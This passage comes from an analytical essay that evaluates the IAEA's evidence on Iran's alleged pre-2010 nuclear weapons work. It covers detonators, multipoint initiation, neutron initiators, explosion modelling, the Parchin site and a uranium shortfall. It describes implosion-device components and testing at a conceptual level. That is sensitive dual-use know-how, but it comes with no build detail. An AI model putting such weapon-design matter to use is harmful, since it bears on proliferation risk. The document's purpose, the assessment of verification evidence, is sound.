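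These visits added more to the documents' credibility than Iran's confirmation of names had. A forger can find the names of officials in public sources, but would need to have been inside a particular workshop, or have good intelligence from someone who had, to describe accurately what it looks like and can make. The visits therefore made pure invention less plausible, but they could not establish what the workshops had made in 2002 and 2003. Inspectors arrived twelve years later, at businesses that may have had many customers, and the IAEA reported no finding about missile parts.

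The Final Assessment reports no new information on the other two areas, test preparations and the firing system, and summarises the 2011 information without assessing it. On test preparations, the IAEA had a member state's information that Iran had tried out its firing equipment over the distance that a deep shaft would require, and a Farsi document on the logistics and safety of a test. A second state had told it that the arrangements in that document matched those of real nuclear tests. On the firing system, it had only the alleged studies documentation, which Iran had dismissed in 2008 as "an animation game". The argument over whether the documents were genuine did not advance until 2018, when Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear records.

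## Detonators, explosives tests and computer models: work with more than one possible purpose

Iran told the IAEA in 2008 that it had developed fast-acting detonators, and it later acknowledged work on systems that set off an explosive charge at many points at once. Because the IAEA knew this technology existed, it mattered less whether the alleged studies documentation was genuine. The IAEA still had to judge what Iran wanted the technology for, and material accountancy was little help because most of this work needs no uranium.

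### "Relevant to" a nuclear weapon and "specific to" one

In the main part of *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011), the report that carried the 2011 Annex, the IAEA listed activities "relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" and added that some of them also had civilian uses while others were "specific to nuclear weapons". An activity is relevant if a weapons programme would need it or benefit from it, which includes using a good lathe, and specific if its only use is in developing a nuclear weapon.

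An activity relevant to nuclear weapons is stronger evidence of a weapons programme if few states without a programme would carry it out. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has a weapons programme, and that 90% of states with one would develop a certain detonator. If 45% of states without a programme would also develop it, finding the detonator raises the probability of a programme to 67%. If only 9% would, the probability rises to 91%. Nobody has such figures for real technologies. The IAEA instead described their other uses with words such as "few", "limited" and "growing", and the strength of its case depends largely on these descriptions.

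Almost no state without a nuclear weapons programme would carry out work specific to such weapons, so the main question about that work is whether it happened, and a state has every reason to deny it. Iran acknowledged its detonators, some initiation systems, general neutron research and models of conventional explosions, and gave reasons for them unrelated to nuclear weapons. It denied the versions of this work that would have been hardest to explain without a weapons programme. The IAEA could therefore be sure that the acknowledged work had happened, but not of its purpose. Its evidence for the denied work came mostly from other governments.

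### Procurement enquiries

Iran's purchases were the weakest of these indicators. According to the 2011 Annex, people associated with the AMAD Plan had bought or tried to buy high-speed switches, high-speed cameras, neutron sources, radiation detectors and training courses on subjects such as shock waves. The IAEA explained how each could help a nuclear weapons programme and acknowledged that they had other uses. For example, a high-speed camera can record a test of a nuclear weapon component, but ordinary ordnance laboratories also need such cameras.

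Iran's purchasing methods looked more suspicious. The IAEA had information that ostensibly private companies had concealed the real purpose of purchases for the AMAD Plan. Several member states said Kimia Maadan, the small firm from the green salt documents, was a cover company that also helped Iran's civilian atomic energy organisation with its purchases.

Iran said that sanctions had made it difficult for its atomic energy organisation to buy equipment, which gave it a reason to use false buyers. In 2015 the IAEA wrote that Iran had bought through unconnected companies primarily for its nuclear fuel cycle, which disguised the final user. The secrecy shows that Iran was getting around trade restrictions, but not which part of the programme a particular item was for, especially if one company bought for more than one part.

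On 16 September 2015 Iran confirmed that it had enquired about a high-speed camera, but said it wanted the camera for a conventional purpose and never bought it. It also repeated an earlier denial that a certain company had tried to acquire high-speed switches. If Iran never bought the camera, inspectors had none to examine, so the IAEA had little to check. The IAEA wrote that it had received no further information since the 2011 Annex and knew of no attempts to buy such items after 2007. It drew no conclusion about procurement and left the subject out of its overall assessment.

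### Exploding bridgewire detonators

Exploding bridgewire (EBW) detonators are safe to handle and can fire almost simultaneously, as an implosion device requires. The alleged studies documentation described how Iran had developed them in 2002 and 2003, together with electrical equipment that could fire several at once.

In 2008 Iran told the IAEA that the detonators were for civil and conventional military uses, and that it had mastered the technology before 2002. It gave the agency a paper that two Iranian researchers had presented at a conference in Iran in 2005. The researchers, who were from Malek Ashtar University and an air defence manufacturer in Tehran, published a similar paper at an international conference later that year. Open publication suggests that their employers did not consider the technology very secret, but it does not show who else was using it.

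Iran also supplied a foreign document showing a civilian use for detonators that fire simultaneously, but did not explain why it needed them itself. In the 2011 Annex the IAEA recognised that non-nuclear uses existed, "albeit few". It was particularly concerned that Iran might combine the detonators with a multipoint initiation system.

In 2014, Iran explained why it needed the detonators, as it had agreed to do under the Framework for Cooperation. The meeting that May was the first technical exchange on possible weapons work since 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Provides Detonator Details to IAEA*. Iran said that its Ministry of Defence had decided in December 2000 to develop safer detonators to prevent accidents with conventional explosives. It said that an industrial group connected to the ministry did preliminary work and that further work from 2002 was successful.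 Iran also showed the IAEA a video of experiments, which it linked to its aerospace industry.

Iran also gave the IAEA a list of five accidents, but the IAEA found that they fell outside the relevant period and were unrelated to the detonator programme. On 15 October 2015, the last day the Road-map allowed for such exchanges, Iran produced a table of six more. All six happened within the relevant period and involved explosives, but at least one did not appear to be related to a detonator.

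The second list is better evidence than the first, because up to five of its accidents may have involved detonators. But it came 17 months later, and a ministry that had started a programme because of certain accidents should have been able to name them the first time. Even a perfect list would have shown only that the ministry had a reason to want safer detonators, and a weapon designer wants safe detonators too. The IAEA also noted that Iran had not explained the activities it had carried out between 2000 and 2003, according to the agency's information.

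Iran's other explanation was that its oil and gas industry had needed EBW detonators around 2007 for severing devices in deep boreholes. It presented the results of a few tests of simultaneous firing. Iran said that it had suspended the project in 2008 because of the IAEA's interest in the detonators, and that work on single detonators for the industry began in 2013.

The IAEA judged this use "not inconsistent with specialized industry practices", which means only that it was possible. But a need that arose in 2007 cannot explain why Iran developed the detonators several years earlier. The work that began in 2013 used single detonators, so it does not explain an interest in firing several together.

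Iran nevertheless said in a September 2014 note to the agency that it had proved the civilian purpose of the detonators and that the issue was closed (Iran Watch, *Communication Dated 19 September 2014 Received from the Permanent Mission*, 2014).

Robert Kelley, the former IAEA director who doubted the evidence for the later years, told Jenkins of the website LobeLog that the detonators were standard in almost all conventional military applications and in mining. He found it "odd" to treat them as an indicator of a weapons programme. Iran Watch's *Iran Refuses to Allay Suspicion of Nuclear Weapon Work*, by contrast, describes Iran's work on detonators, high explosives and neutron modelling as "uniquely useful for nuclear weapons". This goes too far for the detonators, because even in 2011 the IAEA accepted that they had other uses. Kelley's claim is hard to check without market figures, but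 if it is right, the detonators alone are very weak evidence of a weapons programme.

In the Final Assessment, the IAEA came somewhat closer to Kelley's position. It assessed that Iran's detonators had "characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device", but acknowledged "a growing use" of such detonators for civilian and conventional military purposes. Iran cited the second statement in its favour in a reply that the IAEA circulated as *Communication du 7 janvier 2016 reçue de la mission permanente* (2016).

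The change from "limited" to "growing" is less of a concession than it seems, because a growing market can still be small. Judging Iran's motives depends on how common the other uses were between 2000 and 2003, when Iran was developing the detonators, but the IAEA did not say when the growth occurred. If most of it came later, the inference is about as strong as in 2011.

### Multipoint initiation and the foreign expert

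A single detonator sets off an explosive at one point, and the explosion spreads outwards from there. In an implosion device, the explosion has to press inwards evenly from all sides, so a multipoint initiation system sets off the charge over its whole surface.

A member state told the IAEA that Iran had obtained the design concept for such a system. The agency confirmed that the concept existed and which country it came from, and nuclear-weapon states said that some known nuclear devices used it. This confirmed that the concept was relevant to a weapon, but not that Iran had obtained it. In May 2008 Iran replied that it did not understand the subject and had done no work of this type.

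According to the same member state, the IAEA's only source for this account, Iran had used the system on a hemispherical explosive charge in at least one large experiment in 2003, with high-speed instruments to record how the charge exploded. Both the shape of the charge and the instruments bring the experiment much closer to what the developer of an implosion device would need.

The agency had better information about a foreign expert who might have helped. It met him, read his publications and verified through three separate sources, including the expert himself, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. A member state said that he had spent much of his career working on this technology in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. His stated task in Iran was to help set up production of nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form when certain explosives detonate in a closed chamber.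 He also lectured on the physics of explosions.

Iran later confirmed that the expert had been there from 1996 to 2001 and said he had worked on nanodiamonds. That is plausible given his background. But he could have passed on what he knew about initiating and measuring explosions while doing this work, so a genuine diamond project would not rule out help with a weapon.

The IAEA found the details of the 2003 experiment consistent with his publications. This could mean that Iran had learned from him, but anyone fabricating an account of the experiment could have read the same publications. In 2011 the agency reported "strong indications" that his work had assisted Iran's development of the system. In 2015 it wrote only that Iran "could have benefitted" from him, and did not explain the weaker wording.

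Iran agreed in May 2014 to exchange information on the initiation of high explosives, but the first meetings achieved little. In October the IAEA described its concerns in detail and asked questions, and in November Iran gave some explanation of published papers. Amano reported in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2014) that none of Iran's explanations enabled the agency to clarify the issue. He also complained that one member of his team had missed the October meeting for lack of an Iranian visa, the fourth time this had happened to the same person.

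Iran gave a fuller account in August and September 2015. It said that it had needed multipoint initiation since the mid-1990s for a conventional military purpose, and had begun to make the project operational in 2007. On 30 September it showed IAEA experts examples of a device that it had apparently developed to make conventional munitions work better. It had filled several of these devices with explosives and fired them. Iran said that it had also investigated a cylindrical version for an unspecified conventional purpose, and again denied any work on spherical or hemispherical systems.

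The devices made the conventional purpose more believable than a written statement could have. They also made Iran's May 2008 answer look worse. That answer concerned a document about a different shape, so it does not strictly contradict the later account. Still, it was strange for the government to call the subject incomprehensible when its own military had wanted the technology for more than ten years.

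Iran added that its tests had been empirical, meaning that it fired the device to see how well it performed, with no specification for how it should function and only limited measurements. This would be a reasonable way to improve a munition, where the result is what counts, but someone developing an implosion device needs to measure whether the explosion was even. If Iran carried out the 2003 experiment with the instruments that the member state described, its 2015 account leaves out those measurements, which are the most important part.

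The location of that experiment caused further confusion. In 2011 the IAEA placed the large-scale experiments "in the region of Marivan", a town in western Iran. In 2015 it corrected this to a location called "Marivan", which was not in that region. In a reply that the IAEA circulated in January 2016, Iran presented the correction as proof that no experiment had taken place in the region of Marivan. That was true of the region, but the IAEA had only changed the experiment's location and had not withdrawn the claim that it took place. For four years, Iran had been able to deny the incorrect location without having to discuss the actual one. The subject remained open for another decade, and The Jerusalem Post reports that the IAEA then called it "no longer outstanding" but not "resolved".

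After 2011, member states also reported smaller experiments from the early 2000s on initiation, instruments and safety standards. Two member states had described tests after 2003 of a scaled-down version of the hemispherical system, but the IAEA wrote in 2011 that these tests were connected with non-nuclear applications.

In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran's initiation technology was relevant to a nuclear weapon but also had "a small number of alternative applications". This is a stronger statement than the one about detonators because the alternatives are few. But the conclusion would be true even if Iran had worked only on the versions of the technology it admitted to. The agency described the 2003 experiment as having happened but made no separate finding that it had.

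### Judging the items one by one or together

Iran expected the IAEA to close each item once Iran had explained it. Under Amano's procedure, however, the agency would have to integrate all the outstanding issues, including the detonators, into a "system" and then assess it as a whole, according to the IAEA's *Aplicación del acuerdo de salvaguardias en relación con el TNP* (2014). In a September 2014 note reproduced by Iran Watch, Iran objected that nobody had authenticated the documents, so there was no "system" to assess. It added that the procedure went against the step-by-step approach of the Framework for Cooperation.

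The IAEA was right in principle that several dual-use technologies can together point to a weapon, even if each has another plausible explanation. But each new item counts fully as additional evidence only if it is independent of the others, as is also true of reports from several governments.

These items may well not be independent evidence of nuclear weapons work. A conventional munitions laboratory might want better detonators, better initiation, high-speed cameras and computer models of explosions for a single project. If a state that has one of these for innocent reasons nearly always has the others, finding a second adds almost no evidence. The combination is much stronger evidence when it includes something a munitions laboratory would not want, such as a neutron source that works under explosive shock.

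Iran had a fair practical complaint, though, because a state gains little by explaining an item if the agency keeps that item open until it has assessed all the others. The agency had given Iran some credit for its explanation about oil wells, but no assurance that the subject was closed.

### The neutron initiator

In 2008 the Director General told the Board that, apart from the uranium metal document, the IAEA had no information on Iran designing or making a neutron initiator, which supplies the neutrons that start the chain reaction.

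By 2011 one member state had told the agency that Iran had worked on small capsules that could hold the nuclear material for a neutron source, and another that Iran might have tested how well they produced neutrons. The design was consistent with information that the clandestine supply network had allegedly given Iran. The test location was reportedly decontaminated afterwards, which makes the claim harder to check because it would explain why inspectors might find nothing there. The claim of a four-year programme starting around 2006, whose source Kelley had asked the IAEA to justify, also came from a member state.

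Before the Road-map began, the IAEA decided that one of its indicators that Iran had manufactured such sources was "weaker than previously considered". It did not say which indicator or why, so readers of the 2011 Annex cannot tell which statements about the initiator to discount.

In September 2015 Iran denied any practical or theoretical work on shock-driven neutron sources. It supplied information on general neutron research and a list of foreign publications. It also confirmed that an Iranian institution used a plasma focus, a laboratory machine that produces short pulses of neutrons electrically, to develop and test detectors. IAEA staff saw an institution's neutron research capabilities on 9 October.

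Iran was being open about a related subject. The ability to measure short neutron pulses would be useful to a weapons programme, but many physics laboratories need it too. The visit could not show whether Iran had made the capsules, because nobody claimed that the laboratory was involved with them.

The IAEA drew no conclusion about the neutron initiator in 2015 and left it out of the overall assessment. This omission does not clear Iran, because when the IAEA had looked for something and found no indications, as with activities traceable to the supply network's design information, it said so. The most likely explanation is that it had too little evidence for a finding either way.

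### Computer models of a nuclear explosive

Computer modelling is the only area in which the IAEA's Final Assessment stated outright that Iran had worked on a nuclear explosive device. The calculations are of two main kinds. Hydrodynamic models describe how a material moves when an explosion makes it flow like a liquid, and designers of armour-piercing munitions also use them. Neutron transport models describe how neutrons move through a material and are routine in reactor physics. Predicting a nuclear explosion requires combining the two to calculate how a compressed core would behave and how much energy it would release.

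Two member states told the IAEA that Iran had carried out computer modelling studies in 2008 and 2009. The agency had seen the models and results, and wrote in the 2011 Annex that it was unclear how such studies could apply to anything other than a nuclear explosive. The dates made the claim important because, as the Arms Control Association's *Is AP's "Iranian Graph" Explosive News?* pointed out, the most troubling evidence came from the programme that US intelligence believed Iran had halted in 2003, but the reported modelling came years later.

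The IAEA had other information that fitted this claim but proved less:

- In 1997, according to a member state, Iranian representatives had asked an institute in a nuclear-weapon state for training in neutron calculations and in how shock waves affect metals. Iran said in 2008 that nothing supported this.
- In 2005, according to a member state, the organisation that had succeeded the AMAD Plan arranged to set up a centre for hydrodynamic calculations and a databank on how materials behave at different pressures and temperatures.
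- In the same year, according to a different member state, a senior official of that organisation asked Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran for help with calculations on uranium under compression by explosives.

The agency also did its own search of the scientific literature and found papers on neutron modelling from Shahid Beheshti and Amir Kabir universities, and other Iranian papers on modelling explosions. It acknowledged that such studies were common in reactor physics and conventional weapons research. The papers showed that Iran had people with the necessary skills, but so would any country with a reactor and a defence industry.

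### The diagram leaked to the Associated Press

In late November 2012, the Associated Press published some of the secret evidence, a diagram leaked by officials from a country critical of Iran. Its curve was supposed to show a simulated nuclear explosion of 50 kilotons, more than three times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A senior diplomat confirmed that it was one of the diagrams behind the IAEA's 2011 statement, according to the Associated Press' *Supposed Iranian nuke graph off; UN still worried*.

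That same week, two physicists, Butt and Dalnoki-Veress (2012), wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the diagram contained a massive error. Its vertical axis was labelled in kilotons per second, and the figures, taken literally, give an explosion of nearly 2 million kilotons, about 35 times the largest nuclear test. The physicists called the diagram either slipshod analysis or an amateurish hoax.

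David Albright, the former inspector, found that the total came to about 50 kilotons if the axis was in joules per 10 nanoseconds. His arithmetic is right, since a kiloton is about 4.2 trillion joules, which makes one kiloton per second about 42,000 times one joule per 10 nanoseconds, and 2 million divided by 42,000 is just under 50. This suggests that the curve came from a consistent calculation and that someone mislabelled the axis, though a forger could have made that mistake as easily as a scientist.

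The senior diplomat told the Associated Press that the IAEA suspected a scientist, Majid Shahriari, of having simplified the diagram for Iranian officials who would not have understood the original. The agency also had a spreadsheet, apparently by Shahriari, with data that gave the correct yield. This would explain the error, but outsiders could not see the spreadsheet, and nobody could ask Shahriari, who had been assassinated in 2010. The diplomat said the IAEA had noticed the flaw shortly after receiving the diagram in 2011. The agency's 2011 Annex did not mention any flaw.

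The curve also resembled a graph in a published paper about an 18-kiloton explosion, according to an IPS article carried by Common Dreams (2012). Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believed that whoever made the diagram had copied the published one. Butt thought that someone might have crudely adapted it to 50 kilotons, perhaps without running a computer model. If so, the diagram is poor evidence of technical skill. It remains unclear who did the copying, since the paper was available to both Iranian scientists and foreign intelligence services.

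Butt and Dalnoki-Veress argued that even a genuine diagram would not be proof of a weapons programme, and they put its sophistication at the level of a graduate or advanced undergraduate course. Arms Control Wonk's *Iran, Immunity and Diagrams* (2012) also treated the diagram's authenticity and its significance as separate questions. Its author saw very strong evidence of a covert weapons programme up to 2003, but thought that Iran had more or less suspended it since.

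These objections show that work "specific to" nuclear weapons may not be part of a weapons programme. A physicist might calculate a bomb's yield out of curiosity or as an exercise. To show that the calculation belongs to a programme, an investigator also needs to know who asked for it and what they did with the result. The diplomats told the Associated Press that other documents, still secret, supported their suspicions. That may be true, but the public could judge only the document with the mistake in it.

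### Iran's answers on modelling and the 2015 conclusion

In October 2014, the IAEA and Iran discussed the agency's information on modelling. Iran said that the published papers on neutron calculations came from the work of one named person, who had written a doctoral thesis. It showed the agency the thesis, which was in Farsi, in April 2015. Iran also said that nobody in the country had ever modelled a nuclear explosive device.

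The papers had an ordinary academic origin in the thesis. But the IAEA also compared them with the studies that member states had described, and noted "some similarity", including matching text and some of the same dimensions and other parameters. If the studies were genuine, this suggests the same people wrote both or one group used the other's work. If the studies were forged, the forger could have taken the text and numbers from the published papers.

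The order of events could decide between these explanations, but the IAEA did not publish the dates. If it received the studies before the papers appeared, nobody could have copied them from the papers, and the match would be strong evidence that the studies came from Iran. The match would be much weaker evidence if the papers appeared first.

Iran wrote in August 2015 that the hydrodynamic modelling work had conventional military applications and was irrelevant to the IAEA's concerns. When the experts met, Iran said it could not discuss the subject because the conventional military side was too important. Few governments would willingly show foreigners the calculations behind their munitions, but in the same weeks Iran showed the IAEA its initiation devices for conventional munitions, so military secrecy did not always prevent it from offering some evidence. It offered none about the modelling,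 and the agency could not check its explanation.

The IAEA assessed, without using the phrase "relevant to", that Iran had carried out computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009. Once it believed that the studies had taken place, it did not have to weigh other purposes, because it considered some of the component arrangements in them specific to nuclear explosives. As a result, it made its most direct statement about weapons work on modelling that Iran completely denied, and was much more cautious about the detonators that Iran admitted.

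The evidence that the modelling took place came mainly from member states. They had supplied more since 2011, including one report of a 2009 project on the behaviour of "materials of concern", and the agency found the new information consistent with what it already had. The agency did not report that inspectors had examined a computer or program in Iran, or that any participant had confirmed the work. Kelley's complaint that he could not evaluate such claims still applied in 2015, because the agency, though more confident, had given outsiders hardly any more evidence.

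The 2015 finding also covers a longer period than the 2011 Annex, which dated the modelling of a nuclear core to 2008 and 2009. It includes work before 2004, based on information that the IAEA said it had received by November 2011, but the agency published no details of that earlier work. The modelling after 2003 matters most for the overall assessment because it is the only weapon-related activity from those years that the agency dated in a finding of its own.

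The IAEA qualified the finding by noting the "incomplete and fragmented nature of those calculations". Read literally, this means that Iran had modelled parts of the problem but had not produced a complete design study. The wording may also reflect gaps in what the agency received, since a state that supplies intelligence may have obtained only part of a larger collection. The caveat makes it unlikely that the IAEA had seen evidence of a finished model, but it does not rule out that one existed.

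The agency also noted that some hydrodynamic modelling applies to conventional explosives. Iran quoted this caveat, but not the finding it qualified, in the reply that the IAEA circulated in January 2016. Iran argued there that any such research had concerned dual-use technologies, for civilian or conventional military purposes, and that the NPT had never prohibited such research. That argument is reasonably strong for detonators, but it does not address the finding that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device. Iran's only response to that finding was to deny it.

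## What inspectors could measure: the Parchin building and the uranium accounts

Explosives and uranium, unlike computer studies, leave physical evidence that inspectors can sample or weigh. In two cases, the IAEA could compare such evidence with what governments had told it. One case concerned a building at Parchin, a military complex south of Tehran, where Iran had allegedly tested parts of a weapon design. The other concerned a research laboratory where inspectors found less uranium than Iran had declared.

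### Two visits to the wrong part of the site

In the early 2000s a member state told the IAEA that Iran was testing high explosives at Parchin, possibly together with nuclear material. Iran allowed two visits in 2005. Inspectors chose which areas to visit from the satellite images they had at the time, and found nothing relevant. The IAEA explained in the 2011 Annex that those areas did not include the building it now suspected.

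By 2011 member states had told the IAEA that Iran installed a large explosives chamber at Parchin in 2000, put up a building around it and used the building until late 2003. They said the chamber was for hydrodynamic experiments, the explosive tests that show whether a design compresses its core evenly. The IAEA did not identify the building until March 2011.

Inspectors missed the right building when they visited Parchin in 2005, so their findings applied only to the areas they did visit. The mistake mattered because they would have reached the building less than two years after Iran reportedly stopped using it. It would also have been in much the same state as in 2003, unless Iran had altered it before February 2005, when the series of images that the IAEA later reviewed begins.

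### The evidence for the chamber

The IAEA had better evidence that the chamber existed than that Iran had used it. Commercial satellite images were consistent with the construction of a building around a large cylindrical object. Iran later raised an earth bank between this building and a neighbouring one, which the IAEA took as a sign that explosions were expected there. The agency used independent evidence, including a publication by the foreign expert who had worked in Iran, to confirm when the cylinder was built, some of its dimensions, and that it was designed to contain explosions large enough for hydrodynamic experiments.

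The IAEA relied on member states for information about what happened inside, because satellite images and publications cannot show this. Member states reported that Iran had made dummy weapon parts from dense substitute materials. The agency examined some of this information directly, but wrote in 2011 that the end use of the parts "remains unclear".

A chamber of this kind can also have an ordinary purpose, such as making nanodiamonds, which was the foreign expert's official task. Iran could therefore have admitted to the chamber and still denied any weapons work, much as it did with the detonators. Instead, it said in 2015 that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. Any good evidence of a chamber there would therefore count against Iran's account, whatever the chamber was for.

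### What satellites recorded from February 2012

In January 2012, the IAEA told Iran where the building was. It asked for access to Parchin in talks at the end of that month and again on 20 and 21 February, and announced after the second round that Iran had refused both times (IAEA, 2012).

Work at the site then began. Satellite images the IAEA described in August 2012 showed large amounts of liquid running out of the building, equipment in the open beside it, and fixtures removed from its exterior. By May, Iran had demolished five other buildings or structures and taken away the power lines, the fences and all the paved roads. It scraped and landscaped a wide area and laid new dirt roads. In August, a covering hid the building.

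Later images appeared to show that Iran had replaced or refurbished the outer walls and replaced part of the roof. In November, the IAEA (2014) reported that work on the walls of the site's two main buildings seemed to have stopped.

Iran replied in a letter of 29 August 2012 that the allegation of nuclear activities at Parchin was "baseless" and that the activities the IAEA had noticed nearby had "nothing to do with" the location the agency had specified.

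The images don't show what was in the liquid that flowed out of the building, what workers did under the cover, or when the chamber was removed. In August 2012 the IAEA still described the chamber as being in the building, and the Final Assessment gives no date for its removal. Iran could have taken it out under the cover or years earlier.

### Who took the samples

Iran let the IAEA into the building in September 2015, under the separate arrangement on Parchin that accompanied the Road-map. The arrangement provided for a visual inspection and environmental sampling, in which a laboratory checks cloths wiped over surfaces for tiny particles and chemical traces. Uranium particles can stay in cracks and ducts for years, so sampling can sometimes detect work that ended long ago.

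According to RFE/RL, the Associated Press saw a draft of the confidential text and reported on 19 August 2015 that Iranians would carry out the inspection themselves. VOA gives the draft's title as "Separate Arrangement II" and quotes the US State Department as saying that the IAEA had "in no way" given Iran responsibility for inspections. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, Amano called such reports disturbing and wrote that the arrangements were technically sound and did not compromise the agency's standards. His statement gave outsiders no way to check these claims, since he said he was legally obliged to keep the arrangements confidential, as with hundreds of others.

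A month later, Amano (2015), in *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, confirmed that the Iranian side had taken the swipe samples. He added that the IAEA had monitored and taken responsibility for the process and could vouch for the samples' authenticity.

Accounts differ on whether any IAEA inspector was present for the sampling at Parchin. The Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015) reports that Behrouz Kalmandi, a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy agency, said none was physically present. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* agrees, and adds that inspectors directed the sampling. But Murphy and Nasralla's *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site* (2015) reports that Western diplomats had told Reuters that IAEA experts at Parchin would observe and oversee the Iranian technicians. Both versions could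 be right if the inspectors followed the work by video from elsewhere in the complex, though none of these accounts describes that.

Radio Zamaneh's *Nuclear agency approves sample protocols at Iranian site* reports that Tero Varjoranta, the IAEA's head of safeguards, said the controls included video and still cameras, GPS tracking and prior agreement on the sampling points. Varjoranta also cited 40 other cases in which a country's own citizens had collected samples. Olli Heinonen, who had earlier held the same post, knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible weapons work had collected its own samples. Both statements could be true, because Varjoranta's 40 cases may all have involved countries that were not under such investigation.

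The cameras and GPS could show that a cloth had touched the agreed surface, and the chain of custody, a continuous record of who held the samples, could show that the laboratory had tested the same cloth. The IAEA made both claims in the Final Assessment, and they are a good answer to the suspicion that Iran had swapped the samples.

Cameras are less effective at making up for the absence of an experienced inspector, who might notice fresh paint or a gap behind a duct and decide to take a sample there. Someone else can follow instructions and still wipe carelessly, and a camera may not pick that up.

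### The visit and the laboratory results

Amano and Varjoranta entered the building on 20 September 2015, becoming the first IAEA officials to visit the location. They saw no chamber or associated equipment, but they did see signs of recent renovation, a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that looked incomplete. The IAEA did not say what the floor or the ventilation might indicate. It concluded only that the chamber was not in the building on that date.

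The samples provided a test of Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals for explosives since it was built. Such storage should have left some traces, but the laboratory found no explosive compounds or precursors that would have indicated long-term storage.

This result weakened Iran's account but did not disprove it, because a renovation thorough enough to remove other traces could have removed these too. Iran could hardly argue this, however, because it had told the IAEA in 2012 that the reported work had nothing to do with this location. Poor sampling might also explain the result, but Iran's own staff had taken the samples. The IAEA used mild wording, writing that its information "does not support" Iran's statements on the building's purpose.

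The evidence for the chamber came from images, not from the missing residues. Iran challenged the images on 14 October 2015 with an aerial photograph of its own. The IAEA then obtained new satellite images from different sources, including a commercial one. These supported the earlier indications that a large cylindrical object had been at the location in the summer of 2000. This is the best-supported claim about Parchin, because images of the same place from two satellites are unlikely to contain the same error.

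The laboratory also found two particles of uranium, which the IAEA reported in a footnote. They appeared to be chemically processed natural uranium. Natural uranium, which has the same mix of isotopes as the ore, cannot serve as the core of a bomb but can stand in for the core in a test.

There were only two particles. They could have been left over from a test and missed in the cleaning, or carried in on a boot or a piece of equipment from a place where Iran openly processed uranium. The IAEA judged that so few particles of this composition and shape were "not sufficient to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material", but did not say how many would have been enough.

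A small number of particles would have been hard to interpret even in an untouched building. A properly working chamber would have kept most of the debris inside, and the chamber was gone. The IAEA had pointed out in 2011 that Iran could avoid contaminating the site by using a chamber or substitute materials.

### What a cleaned site can show

It is far more plausible that Iran was responding to the IAEA's request than that the timing of the work was a coincidence. Satellite images show virtually no activity at or near the building from February 2005 to January 2012, yet by May 2012 Iran had demolished five structures. If Iran had planned to redevelop the site anyway, and the work was equally likely to start in any month from 2005 to 2012, the chance that it would start in the four months from February to May 2012 would be 4 in 96, or about 4%.

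It is harder to say what Iran was trying to hide. Parchin was a military complex, and a government may want to keep foreign inspectors from learning about its ordinary munitions, but removing equipment and locking doors would usually be enough for that. Scraping away soil is much more useful for keeping a laboratory from finding particles than for keeping a visitor from recognising a machine. The ground work is therefore the most suspicious part of the operation, although builders also scrape the ground before construction.

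The IAEA described how Iran's activities at the Parchin building affected verification, but it did not assign a motive or write that Iran had cleaned the building to conceal a test. In August 2012 it wrote that its ability to verify its information had been "adversely affected", and in the Final Assessment it wrote that the activities had "seriously undermined" its ability to conduct effective verification.

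Some courts may infer that evidence a party destroyed would have harmed that party's case. The IAEA's Board can act when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. This power was poorly suited to Parchin, because the allegation there concerned explosives and nobody had shown that Iran had brought any nuclear material to the building.

An example with invented figures shows how cleaning the building could weaken the evidence from sampling. An observer initially thinks it equally likely that Iran did or did not use uranium there. If sampling has a 90% chance of detecting past use and never gives a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability of past use from 50% to 9%. If cleaning has cut the chance of detection to 20%, a clean result lowers it only to 44%. The work at Parchin made inspectors less able to detect past use and much less able to clear Iran, so an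 innocent government would have had good reason to leave the building alone.

The IAEA had faced a similar problem before Parchin, at the Lavisan-Shian site. According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, Iran had cleared the site so thoroughly before the IAEA reached it in June 2004 that environmental sampling was impossible, and Iran refused access to the rubble it had removed. The Permanent Mission of Iran's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) still attributed the clearance to the municipality's plan for an expressway, and cited documents that Iran had given the IAEA at the time.

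Two cleared sites are more suspicious than one, but a military that habitually clears any place that interests foreign inspectors would have cleared both, whatever had happened there.

Albright and colleagues also write that Iran tested neutron sources in an explosives chamber at Parchin. The 2015 samples could neither confirm this nor rule it out.

### The shortfall at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory

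The second physical check measured material left over from experiments that Iran had carried out from 1995 at the Jabr Ibn Hayan Multipurpose Research Laboratory. Iran had converted uranium compounds there, partly into metal, without declaring the experiments at the time. The IAEA had kept the leftover material under seal since 2003.

In August 2011 inspectors measured natural uranium metal and process waste that Iran had declared as 270.7 kg. They found 19.8 kg less, a gap of about 7%.

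Inspectors would expect a shortfall if someone had removed uranium without changing the records, but measurement error can also produce one when nothing is missing. To tell the two apart, they need the standard error, the typical size of the error in the comparison between measured and declared amounts. If measurement error is the only cause, about 95% of gaps lie within two standard errors of zero. A gap of 19.8 kg falls in that range only if the standard error is at least 9.9 kg, or 3.7% of the declared amount.

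That would be a large error for solid metal, which inspectors can weigh accurately. It is less surprising for waste, in which the uranium is unevenly spread, so that the result depends heavily on which bits the laboratory happens to analyse. Imagine that 100 kg of the declared uranium was metal, with a standard error of 1%, and that the other 170.7 kg was in waste, with a standard error of 6%. The two errors are then 1 kg and 10.2 kg. Independent errors partly cancel out, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

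√(1² + 10.2²) ≈ 10.3 kg

The gap of 19.8 kg is just within two standard errors, which come to 20.6 kg. Almost all the uncertainty in this example comes from the waste, so weighing the metal more carefully would barely reduce it. The IAEA did not publish the real proportions or errors.

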